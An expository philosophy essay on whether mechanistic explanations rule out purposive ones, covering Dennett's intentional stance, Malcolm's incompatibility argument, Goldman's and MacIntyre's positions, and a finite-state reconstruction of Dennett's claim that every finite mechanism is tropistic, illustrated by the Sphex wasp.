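# Goals and intentions in mechanistic explanations, and Dennett's argument about tropism

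## Mechanistic, goal-directed and intentional explanations

A mechanistic explanation accounts for an event by describing the parts of a system, what they do and how they fit together. An intentional explanation accounts for an agent's behaviour by citing the beliefs, desires and intentions that make it look reasonable. Both kinds of explanation can often be given for the same event. When a driver brakes, a physiologist can trace the nerve signal from her eye to her leg muscles, while a passenger can say that she saw a child step into the road and did not want to hit the child. Philosophers have long disputed whether both explanations can be true at once. They also disagree about whether a mechanistic explanation can include agents and their goals, and about what the goals contribute if it does.

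Daniel Dennett (1973), in *Mechanism and Responsibility*, argued that any behaviour controlled by a finite mechanism is in an extended sense tropistic, meaning that there is some circumstance to which the mechanism will not respond appropriately. He denied that this rules out explaining the behaviour by reasons. His argument is difficult to judge partly because "mechanistic" and "goal-directed" each have several meanings, and writers on opposite sides have not always used them in the same sense.

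### A chess computer's move

Dennett's main illustration is a computer that plays chess. Suppose the opponent attacks the computer's queen and the computer moves it to a safe square. An observer could have predicted this move from any of three stances, and each gives its own explanation of the move.

From the physical stance, an observer predicts what a machine will do from its actual physical state and the laws of nature. To predict a chess computer's move, she would trace the energy of the input through the circuits until, in the machines of 1973, type struck paper and printed the move. Dennett thought this would work in principle but would be pointlessly laborious, because too many physical variables matter in a computer. People mostly use the physical stance for breakdowns, where a single condition explains the failure, such as a computer not responding because it isn't plugged in. It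 is also the only stance from which anyone can predict a breakdown that the designers did not plan.

From the design stance, the observer ignores the physics and reads the program. If the program lists the pieces under attack, scores the possible replies and prints the one with the highest score, she can work out the machine's reply to any move, provided it works as designed. People often predict the behaviour of artefacts this way. A typist knows, without looking inside the typewriter, that a bell will ring as the carriage nears the margin.

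An observer who takes the intentional stance asks what a good reply would be, given the information that the computer has about the game, without starting from its circuits or program. (Dennett capitalizes "Intentional" to distinguish it from the ordinary verb "intend".) A sensible player saves a threatened queen, so the observer expects the computer to move it, and explains the move by saying that the computer "saw" the threat and "wanted" to keep the piece. She assumes that the machine is in working order and that its program is reasonable, but she need not assume perfect rationality. A chess player expects good moves from a new opponent at first and then looks for weaknesses, and on Dennett's account people treat new acquaintances in much the same way. He added that the designers of self-improving programs had already been forced to adopt the intentional stance, because they could no longer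 keep track of the design.

The stances differ in how many assumptions they require. Dennett illustrates this with a simpler machine, a desk calculator. Asked whether it will give 108 as the product of 18 and 6, he works out the answer on paper and says yes. But if the questioner's wife, who is no mathematician, designed the calculator, he cannot rely on the arithmetic and has to read her blueprints. If the questioner has just dropped the machine, he cannot rely on the blueprints either. Each time, Dennett gives up an assumption without asserting its opposite. A physical prediction that the calculator will show 108 does not presuppose that the machine calculates well or imply that it calculates badly. The difference in stance therefore does not settle whether a mechanistic explanation excludes an intentional one, which needs a separate argument.

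Dennett calls anything an intentional system if its behaviour can be successfully predicted from the intentional stance. A hunter adopts this stance when he stalks a tiger by asking what he would do in its place. The test is practical, and Dennett expressly sets aside whether the system really has beliefs. So the fact that a chess computer is an intentional system does not show that anything inside it deserves to be called a wish to save its queen.

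### Two uses of "mechanistic"

Dennett calls the physical and the design stance alike mechanistic and opposes both to the intentional. In keeping purposes out of the mechanistic he followed the usage of his time. Norman Malcolm (1968), in *The Conceivability of Mechanism*, had imagined a finished neurophysiology that could explain and predict every movement of a human body except those due to outside pushes and pulls. Its explanations would share one form:

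- Whenever an organism of structure S is in neural state q, it makes movement m.
- This organism had structure S and was in state q.
- Therefore it made movement m.

Purposes have no place in that form. If a man walks across a room, the theory has no use for the information that he wanted to open a window, or even that he was walking on purpose. Malcolm set beside it the form of an everyday "purposive" explanation:

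- Whenever an organism has goal G and believes that behaviour B is necessary for G, it does B.
- This organism had the goal and the belief.
- Therefore it did B.

In this older use, a mechanistic explanation cites causes and no purposes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015), Descartes, Boyle and other mechanical philosophers of the seventeenth century were reacting against Aristotelian science and its final causes, the ends for the sake of which things happen. They appealed instead to matter, local motion and contact. By this definition, a mechanistic explanation that mentions somebody's goal is a contradiction, but the definition leaves open whether a purposive explanation could also be true of the same movement.

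Philosophers of science now tend to use the word differently. Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000), in *Thinking about Mechanisms*, defined mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" from a starting condition to a finishing one. One of their examples is how a signal passes between nerve cells. A neuron releases molecules of neurotransmitter, the molecules diffuse across a gap and bind to receptors on the next neuron, and the voltage across that neuron's membrane changes. The neurons and molecules are the entities, and releasing, diffusing and binding are the activities. Their organisation includes how close the two neurons are and the order and speed of the steps. Describing all this explains how the signal got across. The explanation doesn't require deducing the result from a universal law, as Malcolm's form does, and Machamer and colleagues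 think that neurobiology has few such laws.

This definition does not exclude entities that have aims. Machamer and colleagues warned against thinking of mechanisms only as systems that push and pull. They took their cases from neurobiology and molecular biology, and left open whether the analysis would also fit cognitive and social mechanisms. Later mechanists loosened the definition further. In the minimal version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives, a mechanism for a phenomenon consists of parts whose organised activities and interactions are responsible for the phenomenon. The mechanism need not work regularly or serve a function. Some philosophers also require the parts to be physical, and Stuart Glennan, in an early proposal, required that one could in principle take a part out of the mechanism and study it elsewhere. A person meets both requirements, and meets Glennan's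 more easily than some short-lived parts of biochemical mechanisms do.

Social scientists have described mechanisms whose parts are people. The sociologist Peter Hedström, quoted in *Mechanisms according to analytical sociology* (2017), treats actors and their actions as the core entities and activities of the mechanisms behind social phenomena. He also wants sociologists to explain an action by the future state that the agent meant to bring about. In *Social Mechanisms*, Ylikoski gives the example of a government that introduces job training, after which youth unemployment falls. To explain how the training lowered unemployment, a sociologist has to say how it changed young people's opportunities, beliefs or desires, how they acted differently as a result, and how their actions together brought the rate down. The sociologist leaves it to psychologists and cognitive scientists to explain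 how a person comes to act on a belief. Mental states are included in this mechanistic explanation as properties of the people who make up the mechanism.

The current definition thus permits agents, but it does not make every intentional explanation mechanistic. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, many mechanists hope to bring intentional explanation within a broadly causal account. Others resist this, drawing on an idea from Dennett's later work that explaining someone's behaviour by goals and intentions places mental states in a rational order as well as a causal one.

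Psychologists sometimes draw the line elsewhere. Lombrozo (2010), in *Causal–explanatory pluralism*, contrasts mechanistic explanations, which cite causes (a knife is sharp because somebody honed it), with teleological explanations, which cite a function or goal (it is sharp because it is for cutting). She likens teleological explanation to Dennett's design stance, which he had himself called mechanistic, so a reader who applies her terms to his essay will misread him. The disagreement is mostly about terminology. A full account of the typewriter's bell would state both what triggers it and what it is for, and Dennett's point was only that nobody need credit the typewriter with beliefs or good sense.

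The contrast also seems to affect what people call a cause. Suppose a gunman fires, a bodyguard rushes to intercept the bullet, and a bystander accidentally trips the bodyguard. The victim's death depends on the bystander, who never touched the victim or the bullet. In Lombrozo's experiments, people who thought of events in terms of goals or functions judged causes largely by this kind of dependence and gave little weight to physical connection. People who thought of events mechanistically were sensitive to both. These experiments show how people judge causes, but don't settle which judgements are right.

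### Three meanings of "goal-directed"

Someone who calls the chess computer's play goal-directed may be describing only how it behaves. If the opponent blocks one line of attack, the computer finds another, and it still reaches checkmate from a wide range of positions. The pattern is that the behaviour reaches the same end from different starting points, and by different means when obstacles arise. An observer can establish this without opening the machine.

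She may mean instead that the machine contains a represented goal, an internal state that stands for an outcome and guides the choice of means to it. Two programs could play exactly the same moves, one by storing a description of checkmate and searching for sequences of moves that lead there, the other by looking up each position in an enormous table of replies. Only the program that searches has a represented goal, and one would have to look at the design to tell which program that was, because their games would be identical. A program might also have a represented goal without showing the pattern, if it stored the description of checkmate but searched so badly that it failed at the first obstacle.

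How much this matters depends on what we want attributions of goals to do. By Dennett's 1973 test, either program is an intentional system as long as the intentional stance predicts its moves. Ylikoski argues in *Micro, Macro, and Mechanisms* that a mechanistic explanation has to represent the causes that actually produced the event, so if it cites goals, preferences or beliefs, the agents must really have them. Behaving as if they had them is not enough, since one can rationalise any behaviour. The two positions are compatible if we read Dennett's as a claim about prediction. But Dennett also spoke of explaining the computer's behaviour, and a program working from a table might satisfy his standard for explanation but not Ylikoski's.

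A goal in the most demanding sense is an intention that someone holds for reasons. A man who runs to catch a bus wants to be on it and believes that he will miss it if he walks, and together the want and the belief make running sensible. Dennett distinguished such cases from those in which a belief or desire is merely a cause. A man's belief that a gun was loaded might bring on a heart attack or lead him to throw himself to the floor, but it gives him a reason only for throwing himself to the floor. Similarly, an obsession with revenge may cause a man's ulcers or lead him to follow his enemy to Burma. A doctor could refute the claim about the ulcers by pointing to the quart of gin that the man drinks each day. The man's own account of why he is making the journey has an authority that his account of his ulcers lacks. It would also make sense to try to argue him out of the journey, but not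 out of the ulcers.

The searching program's description of checkmate guides its choice of moves. Showing that the program has an intention in this sense would require a further argument.

### Tropism

Some movements look purposeful but involve neither a represented goal nor a reason. The word used for them in the debate, "tropism", comes from the physiologist Jacques Loeb, who applied it to forced movements towards or away from a stimulus such as light. His colleague W. J. V. Osterhout wrote in the late 1920s, in the memoir *Jacques Loeb*, that Loeb searched the philosophies of his day in vain for an answer to his problem and then converted to mechanism, which became a kind of religion to him, though he put it to strict scientific test. Loeb's explanation of tropisms started from the symmetry of the animal's body. When light falls more strongly on one side of an insect, the muscles of the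 two sides pull unequally and the insect turns; once both sides receive the same light, it moves straight ahead. An insect can reach a lamp in this way without desiring light, so an explanation of its flight need not mention desire.

Such an insect shows part of the pattern of goal-directed behaviour, since it reaches the lamp from many starting points. But it copes badly when circumstances change, and may keep flying at a flame that burns it. Philosophers shifted the emphasis from what forces the movement to how rigid it is. In their debate, a tropism is a fixed response to a stimulus, and the response continues even when it no longer serves its usual end. Dennett extended the term further, applying it to every finite mechanism, including people.

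### Two questions about goals

Whether a mechanistic explanation may include goal language depends on how "mechanism" is used. Malcolm's use excludes goal language from the start, while the use that Machamer and colleagues introduced does not. Even where goals are mentioned, they may not help explain the outcome. A factor helps explain an outcome when the outcome would have differed had that factor differed and the rest stayed the same. Ylikoski, on similar grounds, would leave out of an explanation whatever makes no difference to the outcome. If a sociologist includes in a mechanism a hundred people who all want something, but the result would have been the same whatever they had wanted, their goals do not help explain it.

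## The view that a mechanistic explanation rules out purposes

People often stop explaining an action by its purpose when they learn that it had a physical cause. In one of the two imaginary cases that open Dennett's essay, a man seems to have aimed a kick at somebody's backside. A doctor then shows that a freak epileptic discharge in the man's brain triggered the nerve impulses that contracted his leg muscles. It would now be pointless to ask what the man had against his victim, and unfair to blame him.

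The other case concerns a man who never says the word "father". He seems otherwise normal, and even expresses surprise that there is a word he can't say. A psychoanalyst thinks that he unconsciously hates his father. A layman thinks that he is joking, and has perhaps bet somebody that he can go a year without saying it. Then a neurosurgeon finds that a tiny lesion in the speech centre of the man's brain, left by an aneurysm, stops him from saying the word. The analyst and the layman now both seem to be wrong, because the man had no reason, conscious or unconscious, for avoiding it.

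Some philosophers have concluded from such cases that, in general, a mechanistic explanation of a human movement makes any explanation of it by desires, beliefs or intentions false. Dennett states this view, the displacement principle, in order to reject it. He finds it in Malcolm's paper and in John Hospers's remark that the more we know about the causes of a person's behaviour, the more we tend to exempt him from responsibility. Hospers's remark is weaker than the principle, since it describes how people react and concerns blame more than explanation.

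The principle has precedents outside medicine. Geologists can trace an earthquake to changes in the earth's crust and mantle, and the hypothesis that an angry god caused it then seems to be ruled out as well as unnecessary. *Agents, Mechanisms, and Other Minds*, which opposes the principle, gives this example and also reports an argument by the philosopher Charles Taylor about a mechanical dog programmed to chase rabbits. An engineer can explain all the dog's movements without using the concept of purpose, and Taylor concluded that its behaviour is not really purposive. If physiologists could explain human movements in the same way, it would seem to follow that human behaviour is not purposive either.

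None of this depends on determinism, the thesis that earlier events necessitate every event. Even if the epileptic discharge had been random, the kick would not have been an action. Strander (1988), in *Tropism and Equivocation*, follows the philosopher Gary Watson in separating the two issues. Determinism is a claim about how events occur, whereas mechanism is a claim about how one can explain them. A successful mechanistic theory that gave only probabilities would pose the same threat, if any, to purposes as a deterministic one. Strander also shows why the principle matters for ethics. If human movements have mechanistic explanations, if mechanistic explanations make purposive ones false, and if responsibility requires purposive explanations, then nobody is responsible for anything. Dennett denies that mechanistic explanations make purposive ones false but accepts the rest of the argument.

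The two medical cases can't establish the principle on their own. In each, a brain fault produces the behaviour whatever the man wants. Even if he had longed to say "father", he would still have failed. To extend the verdict to healthy people, one has to show that a healthy brain also makes a person's wants irrelevant to his movements, as Malcolm tried to do.

### Malcolm's argument

Malcolm supposed that the human body is "as complete a causal system as is a gasoline engine", so a complete neurophysiological theory would state sufficient conditions for its movements. If someone says "Get up!" and a listener gets up, the explanation would start with the sound waves striking the listener's ear and trace their effects through the nerves to the muscles.

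Malcolm's main example is a man who climbs a ladder to get his hat back after the wind has blown it onto a roof. The everyday explanation is that the man wanted his hat and believed he had to climb a ladder to get it. This explanation relies on Malcolm's general premise about goals and beliefs. The premise is false as it stands, because the man might be afraid of ladders or suspect that somebody would take the ladder away while he was on the roof. So Malcolm added the condition that there are no countervailing factors.

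Malcolm thought that this condition makes the premise true by virtue of its meaning. If nothing stood in the man's way and he still did not climb, then he did not really want his hat back. Malcolm took the point from Taylor, who had written that doing something when nothing interferes is part of what we mean by intending it. Malcolm admitted that real cases can be hard to judge, and that sometimes there may be no right answer. A youth might say that he wants to be a trapeze artist and that he believes this requires daily exercise, but often skip the exercise. He may not really have the ambition, he may not believe that the exercise is necessary, or his laziness may be a genuine obstacle.

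The corresponding premise in a neural explanation differs in that it states a fact of nature that might have been otherwise. Suppose physiologists believe that a person's right hand goes up whenever his brain is in a certain state, provided that nothing interferes. The premise remains contingent even if they exclude broken arms, ropes and every other obstacle, because the description of the brain state implies nothing about hands.

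Malcolm used this difference against a popular compromise, which says that both explanations are true but the neural one is more basic. To explain "more basic", he imagined that people always become hungry after a certain number of hours without food. Scientists then discover that a chemical condition of the tissues, "cell-starvation", always produces hunger, and that fasting produces hunger only when cell-starvation occurs. The regularity about fasting depends on the regularity about cells, and would fail if fasting stopped producing cell-starvation. But the premise about goals is true because of what its words mean, so it can't fail and can't depend in this way on a law of nature. For the same reason, no discovery about the brain could show that the premise is false. At most, it could show that the premise never applies, because nobody has any goals.

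Malcolm thought that a complete neural theory would have exactly this result. His argument runs as follows:

1. If the theory is complete, the movements of the man on the ladder have a sufficient cause in his nervous system.
2. He would therefore have moved in exactly the same way even if he had not wanted his hat.
3. A desire or intention causes a movement only if the movement would not have occurred without it.
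4. So the man's desire did not cause his movements, and no desire or intention ever causes a movement.
5. But it is part of the concept of a desire or intention that it affects behaviour when nothing interferes.
6. So if the theory is complete, nobody has desires or intentions.

Malcolm dismissed one way of avoiding this conclusion, which is to say that people do have intentions but something always interferes with them. A man who wants to cross a river and believes he must swim may be unable to swim, afraid of drowning, or unwilling to get wet, but such obstacles exist only on some occasions. If neural causes count as an obstacle on every occasion, then intentions never have any effect, and Malcolm thought that intentions without effects would not be intentions.

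He also illustrated the conclusion with a series of hidden machines. A man turns a door knob and the door opens. But an electric device in the door opened it at that moment, and turning the knob had no influence on the device, so the man did not open the door. He can still say that he turned the knob, until someone discovers another device that turned it independently of his hand. He then says that he at least moved his hand, but a neurophysiologist gives a complete explanation of the hand's motion that doesn't mention his intention.

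The series is persuasive, but Malcolm himself noted where the comparison fails. In the first two cases the man does something that would normally have the desired result, and the device deprives it of its effect. When he moves his hand in the ordinary way, he does nothing further to make it move, so the only thing the neural process could deprive of its effect would be his intention. The devices are also independent of the man and would have worked whether or not he tried to open the door. Treating the nervous system as another such device assumes that it would have worked the same way without the intention, which is what Malcolm had to prove.

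### Three ways of tying the intention to the brain

Malcolm knew his opponents would deny that the man would have climbed the ladder even if he had not wanted his hat. He considered three positions that would justify this denial.

According to the psychophysical identity thesis, the man's intention is the neural state that causes the climbing. Without the intention there would have been no neural state, and he would have stayed on the ground. Malcolm replied that verifying this would require finding out whether the intention is located in the brain, and that it makes no sense to look for an intention's location. One could stipulate that the intention is located where the neural process is, but the identity would then be true by definition rather than discovered. Other identity theorists say that the man's having the intention is the same event as his being in the neural state. They have to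 explain how having an intention and being in a neural state could be one property, rather than two that always occur together. Malcolm said that this seemed hopeless, but he did not argue the point at length.

Epiphenomenalists hold that the neural state causes both the intention and the climbing, and that the intention causes nothing. They too can say that without the intention there would have been no climbing, since the common cause would have been missing. Malcolm objected that on this view the connection between intending and doing is an accident of nature, and the brain might have been wired so that people always did the opposite of what they intended. He regarded this as absurd, because such people would not have intentions.

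A logical behaviourist holds that to intend to climb the ladder is to make certain preparations and remarks and then to climb. On this view, if the man had not had the intention, some of this behaviour would have been missing. All of it has the same neural cause, so the climbing would have been missing too. But a man can intend to climb and then stop because he thinks he will look ridiculous. A behavioural definition of intention would have to list every such obstacle, and many are themselves desires and beliefs. Malcolm saw no reason to think that anyone could complete the definition.

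His objections to epiphenomenalism and behaviourism are stronger than his objection to the identity thesis. His argument therefore depends largely on whether these are the only ways to connect an intention with a brain state closely enough to save the purposive explanation.

Even if they are, Malcolm's conclusion does not yet cover every intention. A driver who suddenly presses the brake may do so intentionally without having formed an intention beforehand. Malcolm held that this kind of intention doesn't cause the braking but is part of what makes it an action, so a complete neural theory might seem compatible with such an intention. He responded by considering longer activities. Someone painting a wall dips the brush in order to paint, and every intentional activity has parts that people do for the sake of the whole. Without purposes, then, there are no intentional activities. Malcolm could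 not prove that all intentional behaviour would disappear with them, but he found this plausible enough to assume.

### The paradoxes of asserting mechanism

Making a statement is an intentional act. If mechanism excludes intentional behaviour, then nobody can state anything, including that mechanism is true. Malcolm held that asserting the doctrine contradicts it, because the assertion is itself a counterexample. He did not claim that the doctrine contradicts itself, since the universe might have contained only organisms whose movements had complete neural explanations and who had no intentions.

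He compared this with a man who says that he is unconscious. The man shows that the statement is false by making it, but he could have been unconscious, and other people could then have said so truthfully. No one else could assert mechanism in this way, because mechanism applies to everyone. A mechanist could avoid the contradiction by exempting himself, but he would then be a kind of solipsist and would have to give up the claim that the neural laws are universal.

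Malcolm's other paradox is that if mechanism is true, a mechanist's statement of it may have a cause, but he can't have a reason for making it, because saying something on rational grounds is acting intentionally. Some philosophers had suggested that a successful neuroscience would force people to replace words like "deliberately" and "by mistake" with better ones. Malcolm thought that this underestimated the difficulty, because if no one ever intends anything, marks and sounds have no meaning and there are no concepts to replace.

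Both paradoxes assume that a complete neural explanation excludes intentions. If it doesn't, a mechanist can assert his view and have good grounds for it, and no paradox arises. People plainly do assert things, so if scientists ever confirmed a complete neural theory, their having argued for it and reported it would be strong evidence that such a theory is compatible with intentions. Malcolm did not claim to have shown that mechanism is false, and he accepted that scientists ought to be able to confirm such a theory. He called the result a harsh and perhaps insoluble antinomy, a conflict between two convictions that are both hard to give up.

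To show what confirmation would be like, Malcolm imagined a small boy running after a ball. A neurological technician can predict every movement of the boy's limbs from the states of his nervous system, without considering where the ball is. The technician can also control the boy's movements by altering those states, and an observer can't tell when this is happening. Later tests show that often, when the boy seemed to be chasing the ball of his own accord, the processes in his brain were the same as when the technician was in control. Malcolm thought that if this happened often enough, we would stop regarding other people as having desires.

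This story conflates two discoveries that have different implications. If the technician is controlling the boy's legs, then what the boy wants probably doesn't matter, just as it doesn't matter what the kicker in Dennett's example wanted. But predicting the boy's movements from his brain states doesn't show that the ball is irrelevant. If the ball rolls to the left, light from it reaches his eyes from a different direction, his brain state changes, and he turns left. A prediction that starts from the brain state can leave out the ball because the ball has already affected the brain.

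Malcolm seems to have felt some of this difficulty. He ended with a "concluding unscientific postscript" about his claim that one sequence of movements can't have both a complete neural and a complete purposive explanation. "I do not believe I have really proved this to be impossible," he wrote. He reported that sounds tended to stop seeming like speech to him when he thought of them as having neural causes, especially when he imagined a technician producing them. He said this might or might not be the effect of a misleading picture. He hoped the paper would provoke a convincing defence of the view that both explanations can be true.

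### Goldman's reply

In a 1969 reply, Alvin Goldman agreed with Malcolm that a desire can cause behaviour only if it is necessary for the behaviour, except in cases of overdetermination, as when two bullets hit a man at the same moment and either would have killed him. But he denied that a desire is unnecessary just because a neural state is sufficient for the behaviour. Malcolm needs that inference to get from the first line of the argument above to the second, and without it he has no case for incompatibility.

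Malcolm's own example of hunger shows why the step fails. Cell-starvation is sufficient for hunger, whether or not the person has been fasting. But it doesn't follow that a woman who skipped lunch would have been hungry even if she had eaten, because then her cells would not have been starved. Similarly, the fact that a neural state N is sufficient for a movement M doesn't settle whether N would have occurred if the person had wanted something else. If N would have been absent without the desire, and nothing else would have produced M, then M would not have occurred without the desire, even though N was sufficient for it.

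The example is limited because fasting is an earlier cause of the starved cells, whereas every cause in Malcolm's closed neural theory is a state of the nervous system. The theory therefore excludes any desire that comes before the neural causes and is separate from them, so Goldman needed a case in which the desire and the neural cause are connected in some other way. According to Jaegwon Kim's *Mechanism, purpose, and explanatory exclusion* (1993), Goldman described a type of situation in which the same behaviour has both a physiological and a rational explanation.

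*Agents, Mechanisms, and Other Minds* proposes one such connection. If human beings consist entirely of physical parts, the man's wanting his hat presumably corresponds, on that occasion, to some complex arrangement of those parts. Had he not wanted the hat, the arrangement would have been different, some of the neural events would not have occurred, and his arms and legs would not have moved as they did. This doesn't require that everyone who wants a hat be in the same kind of brain state, or that wanting a hat and being in that state be one property. The neural explanation leaves out the man's desire because it uses a different vocabulary, so the omission doesn't show that the movements would have occurred without the desire.

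The paper also offers a way to distinguish cases like the epileptic kick from ordinary action. When a person winks, he moves his eyelid, whereas in a twitch something makes it move and he does not move it. Both descriptions can't be true of the same movement. But a physiologist can trace the nerve signals that close the eyelid in either case, and tracing them in a wink doesn't turn it into a twitch. The paper also claims that an intention, as such, could not intelligibly be a cause of a physical motion. A reply to Malcolm doesn't require this claim, and anyone who thinks that intentions affect what people's bodies do would find it awkward to accept.

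Malcolm could still object that a truth of meaning can't depend on the laws of the brain. This is correct, but the argument only requires that whether this man wants his hat depends on the brain. Similarly, it is true by definition that a bachelor is unmarried, but whether a particular man is a bachelor depends on the kind of facts that marriage registers record. Malcolm allowed that a neural theory might show that nobody has desires. If facts about the brain can settle that someone lacks a desire, it is hard to see why they could not also settle that he has one.

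The argument and the reply apply to machines as well as to people. *Malcolm's Argument*, a university course page, points out that every movement of a machine has the same kind of explanation as the neural one for human movements, so by Malcolm's reasoning no machine could act autonomously. But if a man's desires are still relevant when his neural states are sufficient for his movements, then the fact that a machine's internal states are sufficient for its movements doesn't by itself show whether the machine has goals.

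Goldman's reply shows that the two explanations can both be true, but not how they are related. In *Mecanismo, propósito y exclusión explicativa*, the Spanish version of his paper, Kim (1990) defended the principle that no event has more than one complete and independent explanation.

### MacIntyre on rational behaviour

Eleven years before Malcolm, MacIntyre reached a similar conclusion in *Determinism* (1957) from a definition of rationality. He called behaviour rational if and only if "some logically relevant consideration" can influence or inhibit it. For example, a man behaves rationally if he is about to walk to the station but stays at home when he hears that there are no trains. The jerk of his leg when a doctor taps his knee is not rational in this sense, because no information about the knee or the doctor will stop it.

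MacIntyre inferred that if a man's behaviour is rational, the state of his glands or any other earlier cause can't determine it. If giving him better information or a new argument is both necessary and sufficient for changing his mind, there can't on that occasion be other sufficient conditions for the change. So showing that behaviour is rational is enough to show that it has no set of sufficient causes operating independently of the agent's deliberation. On this view, physiologists and psychologists might continue to discover why people behave irrationally, but they could never discover that rational behaviour was causally determined.

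Strander objects that MacIntyre uses the word "determine" in two senses. In the definition of rational behaviour, to determine whether behaviour is rational means to make it count as rational. Glands do not determine rationality in this sense, since the definition doesn't mention them. But MacIntyre's conclusion is about what causes the behaviour, and that doesn't follow from a definition of rational behaviour. Strander illustrates the mistake with dice. Suppose a roll of two dice counts as good if the score is over seven. The score, not chance, then determines whether a roll is good. It would be silly to infer that when somebody makes a good roll, the dice did not fall as they did by chance. Bradley (1959), in *A Note on Mr. MacIntyre's Determinism*, had already made a related objection. According to Strander, Bradley objected that MacIntyre had moved from a fact about people's reasons for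 acting to a fact about the causes of their actions.

The objection is convincing as far as the remark about glands goes. But MacIntyre's remark about necessary and sufficient conditions seems to be about causes from the start, so it needs a separate answer. His definition requires only that a relevant consideration can influence the behaviour. It doesn't follow that on a given occasion a new argument was both necessary and sufficient for the man to change his mind. If it was, he would not have changed his mind without hearing the argument, so any other sufficient condition for the change must be one that doesn't occur unless he hears it. The sequence of neural events in which he hears the argument, understands it and gives way can meet that requirement, though a surgeon pressing on his brain while he hears nothing cannot.

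As worded, MacIntyre's conclusion concerns only causes that operate independently of the agent's deliberation, so a mechanist can accept it. The mechanist denies that the neural causes of a rational action are independent of deliberation, and neither MacIntyre nor Malcolm showed that they must be. Dennett instead read MacIntyre's argument as a claim that anything with sufficient causes is too inflexible to be rational, and replied that rationality is a matter of degree.

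## Dennett's argument that every finite mechanism is tropistic

Dennett thought that MacIntyre was wrong to set rationality against sufficient causes. But he found a "grain of truth" in the idea that a mechanism can't be as flexible as a perfectly rational being would have to be. The chess computer, for example, responds sensibly to an attack on its queen, but it can't play draughts or bridge, and it doesn't respond at all if someone enters a bridge bid. A programmer could add draughts, then bridge, then other games. Dennett asked whether a designer who kept adding abilities could ever finish.

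Dennett thought that a designer can in principle guarantee appropriate responses to a limited number of inputs. Somebody must have stipulated the ends the responses should serve, and each input must have one fixed significance in the environment, or at most a limited number. He had argued at length in *Content and Consciousness* (1969) that no designer can guarantee appropriate responses under all environmental conditions. In the 1973 essay he instead offered a thought experiment, which he hoped would make the claim intelligible even if it convinced nobody.

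### The wasp and its designers

The thought experiment starts from a passage in *The Machinery of the Brain* (1963) by Dean Wooldridge, an engineer and science writer. A female digger wasp of the genus *Sphex* digs a burrow, paralyses a cricket with her sting and brings it back as food for her young. She leaves the cricket on the threshold, goes inside as if to check the burrow, then comes out and drags the cricket in. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside, she brings it back to the threshold and goes inside again. She does this each time the experimenter moves the cricket. Wooldridge wrote that this happened forty times on one occasion, and that the wasp never thought of pulling the cricket straight in.

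Before the experimenter interferes, the wasp seems careful, and an observer might say that she goes inside because she wants to make sure the burrow is safe. The repetition undermines this explanation, because a wasp that only wanted to know whether the burrow was safe would not need to check forty times in a row. Dennett concluded that the experiment shows the behaviour to be a tropism, which works well in normal circumstances but is rigid outside them.

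He then asked his readers to imagine themselves as the wasp's designers. They might add a sub-routine that registers a recent inspection and skips the next one. The improved wasp would pass the test but fail under some other condition, which would require another sub-routine. Dennett held that however many sub-routines they added, some further set of conditions would always expose the mechanical working-out of her response. Her behaviour would eventually become so perceptive that nobody would think of calling it tropistic, but the designers would only have made her control system more complex, without changing its fundamental nature. "In this sense", he wrote, "any behaviour controlled by a finite mechanism must be tropistic."

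This makes the claim plausible without proving it. Even if the designers have found another defeating condition every time so far, the list might run out somewhere. Ruling that out requires a reason why a finite system must leave some condition uncovered. Elementary automata theory, the mathematics of simple idealised machines, provides one, though the essay doesn't.

### A reconstruction with finite states

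The following is a reconstruction of Dennett's argument in a form he did not use. Suppose a controller has N internal states. At each step it receives an input, and the input and its present state together determine its response and its next state. Its history is the sequence of inputs it has received so far, and its present state is its only record of that history.

1. Take N + 1 different histories.
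2. There are only N states, so at least two of these histories leave the controller in the same state.
3. After those two histories, the controller will respond in the same way to whatever comes next.
4. Suppose that any two of the N + 1 histories call for different responses to something that might come next.
5. Then there is a circumstance in which the controller responds inappropriately.

The second line is the pigeonhole principle. If five letters go into four pigeonholes, at least two must be in the same hole. The fourth line is an assumption about the world in which the controller operates, and the conclusion doesn't follow without it.

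Suppose the designers give the wasp a counter with four settings (none, one, two, and three or more) that records how many times she has found her cricket out of place. After one or two removals, she checks the burrow again. Once the counter reaches "three or more", she drags the cricket straight in, so she would stop rechecking the burrow on the third of the forty trials in Wooldridge's example.

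A craftier experimenter takes the cricket away a fourth time, while the wasp is dragging it, and slips a parasitic fly into the burrow at the same moment without her noticing. After three removals she ought to drag the cricket in, and after four she ought to check the burrow first. But her counter has the same setting in both cases, so she drags the cricket in and lays her egg beside the parasite. The designers could change the rule so that she checks whenever the counter is at "three or more". She would then find the fly, but she would also check after the third removal and every later one, so the original experiment would again trap her in repeated checking.

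A fifth setting would solve this problem, but an experimenter could defeat her again by waiting for the fifth removal before introducing the fly. A counter of any size has a first number that it can't distinguish from the one before, and the experimenter can choose that number.

Similar reasoning explains why a simple mechanism may fail by repeating itself. If its input never changes, a controller with N states must return to an earlier state within N steps, and it then keeps repeating the same cycle of states. A clock works by repeating a cycle, but repetition is a fault when nothing in the cycle achieves what the mechanism is for.

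The reconstruction shows that no finite controller can respond appropriately in every possible circumstance if some circumstances depend on arbitrarily long histories. It doesn't show that a controller will ever meet a circumstance it can't handle. For example, a counter made of a hundred on–off switches has 2¹⁰⁰ settings, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰. If somebody moved the cricket once a second, the counter would take about 4 × 10²² years to run out of settings, far longer than the universe has existed.

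If a creature lives for a limited time and can receive only a limited number of different inputs, it faces a finite number of possible histories. Some finite controller would deal correctly with all of them, if only by looking up each one in a table. This is the guarantee that Dennett allowed. The table might be too large for anyone to build, but a creature needs to distinguish only those histories that call for different behaviour. Whether a wasp makes a mistake in her lifetime therefore depends on both how many states she has and how many such distinctions her surroundings require.

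The wasp might also make up for her limited memory by scratching a mark in the sand at each removal. The argument then applies to the larger system of the wasp and her marks, which is still finite as long as the sand is.

### Inputs that do not reveal their significance

A mechanism can fail because its memory is limited, but also because two situations that call for different responses can supply exactly the same inputs. A cricket moved by the wind may look just like one moved by an experimenter, and even a complete record of everything the wasp had ever sensed might not help her tell which had happened. Dennett alludes to this second difficulty when he writes of the "environmental significance" of an input, and it mattered more in his later work.

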